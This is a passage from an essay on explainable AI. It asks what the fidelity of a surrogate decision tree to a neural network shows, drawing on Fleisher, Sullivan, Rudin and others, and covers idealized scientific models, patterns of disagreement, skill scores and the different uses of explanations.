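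Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose treating a surrogate as a scientific theory. They follow constructive empiricism, the philosophical view that a theory must fit all available observations but need not be true of anything unobservable. Their surrogate must match the original on every recorded input, and an algorithm repairs it whenever a new input reveals a disagreement. They demonstrate this with a set of rules for a network that classifies tabular data. Matching every recorded input is a limited achievement, because a list of those inputs and the network's answers would match them too. Müller and colleagues do not guarantee agreement on new inputs or claim that the rules describe the network's true reasoning.

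### Scientific models that are false in their details

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to critics such as Rudin that scientists routinely gain understanding from models they know to be false. In his summary, the critics argue that an explanation model computes something different from the original and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because successful scientific models have the same two defects.

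His best-known example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R. It treats molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. The van der Waals equation corrects for the interactions and for the molecules' own size, using two numbers that depend on the gas. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two formulas give pressures that differ by only 0.4%. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. Physicists can work this out in advance, so they know when the simpler law is good enough.

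Other useful models are much further from the truth. Biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed. These assumptions leave out real influences on evolution so that the long-term benefit of returning favours stands out.

Fleisher argues that LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, simplifies in similar ways. LIME alters an input many times, for example by covering parts of a photograph with grey, and records the original model's outputs. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates those outputs near the original input. This sum is simple enough to follow, and it marks some features as unimportant by leaving them out, much as the ideal gas law leaves out molecular interactions. It also covers only small changes to the input, which are often the changes people care about.

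A bad explanation can also have all these features. A rule that predicts arrest from race alone is simple, leaves out every other factor and isolates one pattern, but it would misdescribe a program that does not use race. Fleisher treats the features only as evidence, alongside a model's accuracy and other virtues, and requires an explanation to contain information about what causes the original model's answers. His defence therefore depends on showing that an extracted model identifies real causes, and fidelity cannot show this. He also concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare now. He concludes that imperfect fidelity does not rule out understanding in principle, which seems right.

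Knoks and Raleigh largely agree, but they point out that physicists choose what a simplified model leaves out, so they have a reasonable idea of when the omission will matter. Nobody knows what a surrogate for a neural network omits, because nobody knows how the network turns its input into an answer.

This objection is too strong when applied to a network's outputs. A researcher can run the network on as many images as they like and record where a tree's outputs differ from the network's, probably more easily than a physicist can measure a gas. The objection is much harder to answer for the network's internal steps, which a researcher can investigate only with experiments that change them.

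Sullivan (2024) objects in *SIDEs* that Fleisher considers what explanation methods aim for without testing whether they succeed. Her example of a failed simplification is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

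Sullivan suggests several tests that an explanation model might have to pass. One is perfect fidelity, which means that the model gives the same output as the original for every input. Another is that removing the features the explanation marks as irrelevant does not change the original's decision. Researchers can relax either test by requiring its condition to hold only with some minimum probability.

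The removal test would show that the rule predicting arrest from race alone omits something the program uses, because changing a person's criminal history would change the program's prediction. To apply the test to a tree, a researcher could cover the parts of a photograph that the tree's path doesn't use and check whether the network's prediction stays the same. As with any ablation, the result would depend partly on what fills the covered area.

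An earlier paper, Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, examines what scientists can learn about the world from a network they do not understand. It compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board represent two groups of people. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are the same kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows how such preferences could produce segregation, but only evidence about why real people move can show that these preferences actually do so. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what we can learn from a network more than the network's opacity does.

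High fidelity between a decision tree and the network it copies shows that the network could be reaching its answers by the tree's steps. Experiments on the network are needed to find out whether it does.

One objection to Sullivan's comparison is that Schelling's model follows a short, known rule, so researchers know what evidence to look for, whereas nobody can state the rule a large network follows. A readable tree avoids this problem because each of its tests suggests a specific experiment on the network. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also challenges Sullivan's account and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities but not what produces them. This description fits a tree well when fidelity is the only evidence for it, and it is close to what Rudin means by a summary of predictions.

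### Three ways to lose 5%

Suppose a tree and a network give different answers on 500 of 10,000 test images, which is a fidelity loss of 5%. The disagreements may be spread evenly over all kinds of image. They may also be concentrated near the network's decision boundary, where its two highest class scores are almost equal, or in one subgroup, such as dogs photographed in snow. These numbers illustrate the three patterns:

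| Pattern | Where most disagreements occur | Fidelity loss there | Fidelity loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | Nowhere in particular | 5% | 5% |
| Decision boundary | 450 disagreements on 1,000 close calls | 45% | 0.6% |
| Subgroup | 500 disagreements on 600 dogs in snow | 83% | 0% |

Even if the disagreements are spread evenly, they must have a cause, because each model always gives the same answer to the same image. The network may respond to something the tree has no test for, such as a faint texture that occurs in all kinds of picture. Its rule might be "car if there is a wheel, unless the texture is present", while the tree tests only for the wheel. On the 95% of images where the models agree, the tree then gives part of the reason but leaves out the exception. If the disagreements come instead from many small, unrelated errors in the tree's thresholds, its explanations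 of those images may be roughly right.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between random and systematic errors. These models translate a network's activations into named concepts and classify images from those concepts. Random mistakes in the concept labels used for training can cancel out, but consistent mistakes, such as always labelling sky and clouds together, change the concept the model learns for "sky".

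If the tree and the network disagree near the decision boundary, the tree predicts the network's answers to clear images very well. But clear images provide little evidence about the network's reasons, because trees that test for wheels, windscreens or roads would all agree with it on ordinary photographs of cars. Borderline images distinguish between such trees better, because some of the usual signs are missing or contradictory. AtomEx's scorecards come close to this pattern, because they do worst on similar classes.

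The boundary also matters for explaining what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Tools like the one by State and colleagues can search for a similar input that the tree classifies differently. The smallest such change ends just across the tree's boundary, where this tree is least reliable as a guide to the network.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how an average can hide errors near a boundary. Burger used a small network that sorted artificial points in a plane into two classes, chose 50 locations where it was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.109 close to these locations and 0.054 over the whole surrounding area. Given how Burger drew the test points, only about 4% of them were close to these locations, so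 a perfect match there would have lowered the overall figure only to about 0.049.

If the disagreements are all on pictures of dogs in snow, a researcher who knows this can restrict the tree to the other 9,400 images, on which it always matched the network, much as physicists use the ideal gas law within its known limits. The disagreements also suggest that the network uses a different rule for dogs in snow, which is worth investigating. If nobody knows about the pattern, the tree will give wrong explanations for most of these pictures while its average fidelity still looks good.

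The consequences are more serious when the subgroup consists of people. Sullivan discusses a network for detecting skin cancer that was trained mainly on images of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. If few test images showed dark skin, a surrogate tree for such a network could fail mostly on dark skin and still have an overall fidelity of 95%.

The overall loss also depends on the mix of images. If dogs in snow made up 60% of the images instead of 6%, the same tree would disagree with the same network on 50% of all images.

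A stricter threshold would not solve this problem, because a tree with 99% fidelity can still disagree with the network on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the images. But a tree with only 80% fidelity can be a reliable guide to the network's answers if all its disagreements are in a known fifth of the images.

Measuring fidelity separately for each group helps, but it takes many images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If a tree agrees with a network on all 50, it could still disagree with the network on almost 6% of all images in that class, at the 95% confidence level. Researchers also have to think of a group before they can check it.

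### Comparing reasons as well as answers

None of these figures shows whether the tree and the network respond to the same features on the 95% of images where they agree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar question with eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. Sentences were removed one at a time, and the change in each model's preference for one answer over the other was recorded. For the median pair of models, the R squared between the two models' preferences was 0.72, but between the effects of removing sentences it was only 0.45.

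Even the higher figure is partly due to both models tending to be right. For one pair, the R squared of the preferences was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer. On questions that both models answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could even reverse. These models were trained separately, whereas a surrogate tree is trained to copy its network, so the tree might match the network's reasons better. A researcher could test this by covering the same parts of a photograph for both and comparing how their answers change.

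An approximate model that uses named concepts may not share the original network's reasons either. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that an image classifier built on random mixtures of a network's activations can be about as accurate as one built on meaningful concepts. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the mixtures are c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The final classifier can recover both activations, because a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7. It can therefore reproduce the network's answers even if the mixtures are given arbitrary names, such as "wing" and "beak".

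### How much fidelity different uses need

Sullivan argues that researchers should first decide what an explanation is for, because that determines which distortions are acceptable. Someone who wants to predict a network's answers needs high fidelity on the kinds of image they expect, but does not need the tree to work as the network does. The required level depends on how well they could do without the tree. Burger measures this with a skill score,

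1 − (the surrogate's disagreement with the original) / (a reference predictor's disagreement with the original).

Suppose a network classifies 96% of scans as "no tumour". A constant guess of "no tumour" then differs from the network's output on the other 4%. A tree with a fidelity loss of 5% has a skill score of 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, so it predicts the network's output worse than the constant guess. The same loss would be excellent for a network that outputs 1,000 classes equally often.

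A tree with much lower fidelity can be enough for finding faults, because a researcher can check each suspicion on the network itself. Fleisher describes a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but, as LIME revealed, relied on snow in the background. If a tree suggests such a rule, a researcher can add snow to pictures of huskies and see whether the network's classifications change. A false lead wastes some time. A surrogate that points to a real fault may still be worth using, even though Rudin is right that it leaves two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

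Overall fidelity can mislead someone looking for a network's faults, because a tree can match most of the network's answers while repeating few of its mistakes. They should therefore measure fidelity on the images the network gets wrong. The network may also use a feature, such as snow, that the tree doesn't test for.

Justifying a single decision is much more demanding. Fleisher writes that if a bank tells an applicant it refused a loan because their income was too low, income should be what drove the decision. The tree has to agree with the network on this applicant and identify the actual reason, and its average fidelity is little evidence that it does either. Sullivan likewise thinks that passing a test only with high probability may be acceptable when an explanation is used to find faults, but not when people want to know the actual reason for a decision. She argues in *Inductive risk,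 understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a greater risk from error calls for stronger validation and more transparency.

A doctor might want to know whether a network flagged a mole because of its irregular border. A researcher could smooth the border in the photograph, leave the colour unchanged and run the network again. If the network still flags the mole, the border was probably not necessary for the decision, even if a tree with 99% fidelity tests for it. If no such experiment supports the tree's reason, the tree should not be used to justify the decision.

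One can also stop using the network and deploy the tree. The tree then explains its own predictions exactly, so only the loss of accuracy matters, not fidelity to the network. Copying the network's mistakes is useful when the tree is meant to explain the network, but it is a defect when the tree replaces it. The tree also doesn't have to learn from the network. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate was less accurate than a simple model trained directly on the data.

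Rudin prefers to use an interpretable model in place of the original wherever one is accurate enough. The CORELS algorithm, which searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a three-rule model that uses only age and criminal history and is about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1%, while interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

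These examples use data whose features already have clear meanings. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is far more accurate on images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Trees that test pixels are far less accurate than networks on photographs. Wan and colleagues' tree, if deployed on ResNet-18's features, would replace only the network's last layer.

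The loss of accuracy is an average too, so the extra mistakes could all affect one group. Vidal and Ferry also describe hybrid models, which use an explicit rule to send some inputs to a black box. A hospital could use a tree for the scans it classifies reliably and a network for the others, so that at least the tree's decisions would have exact explanations.
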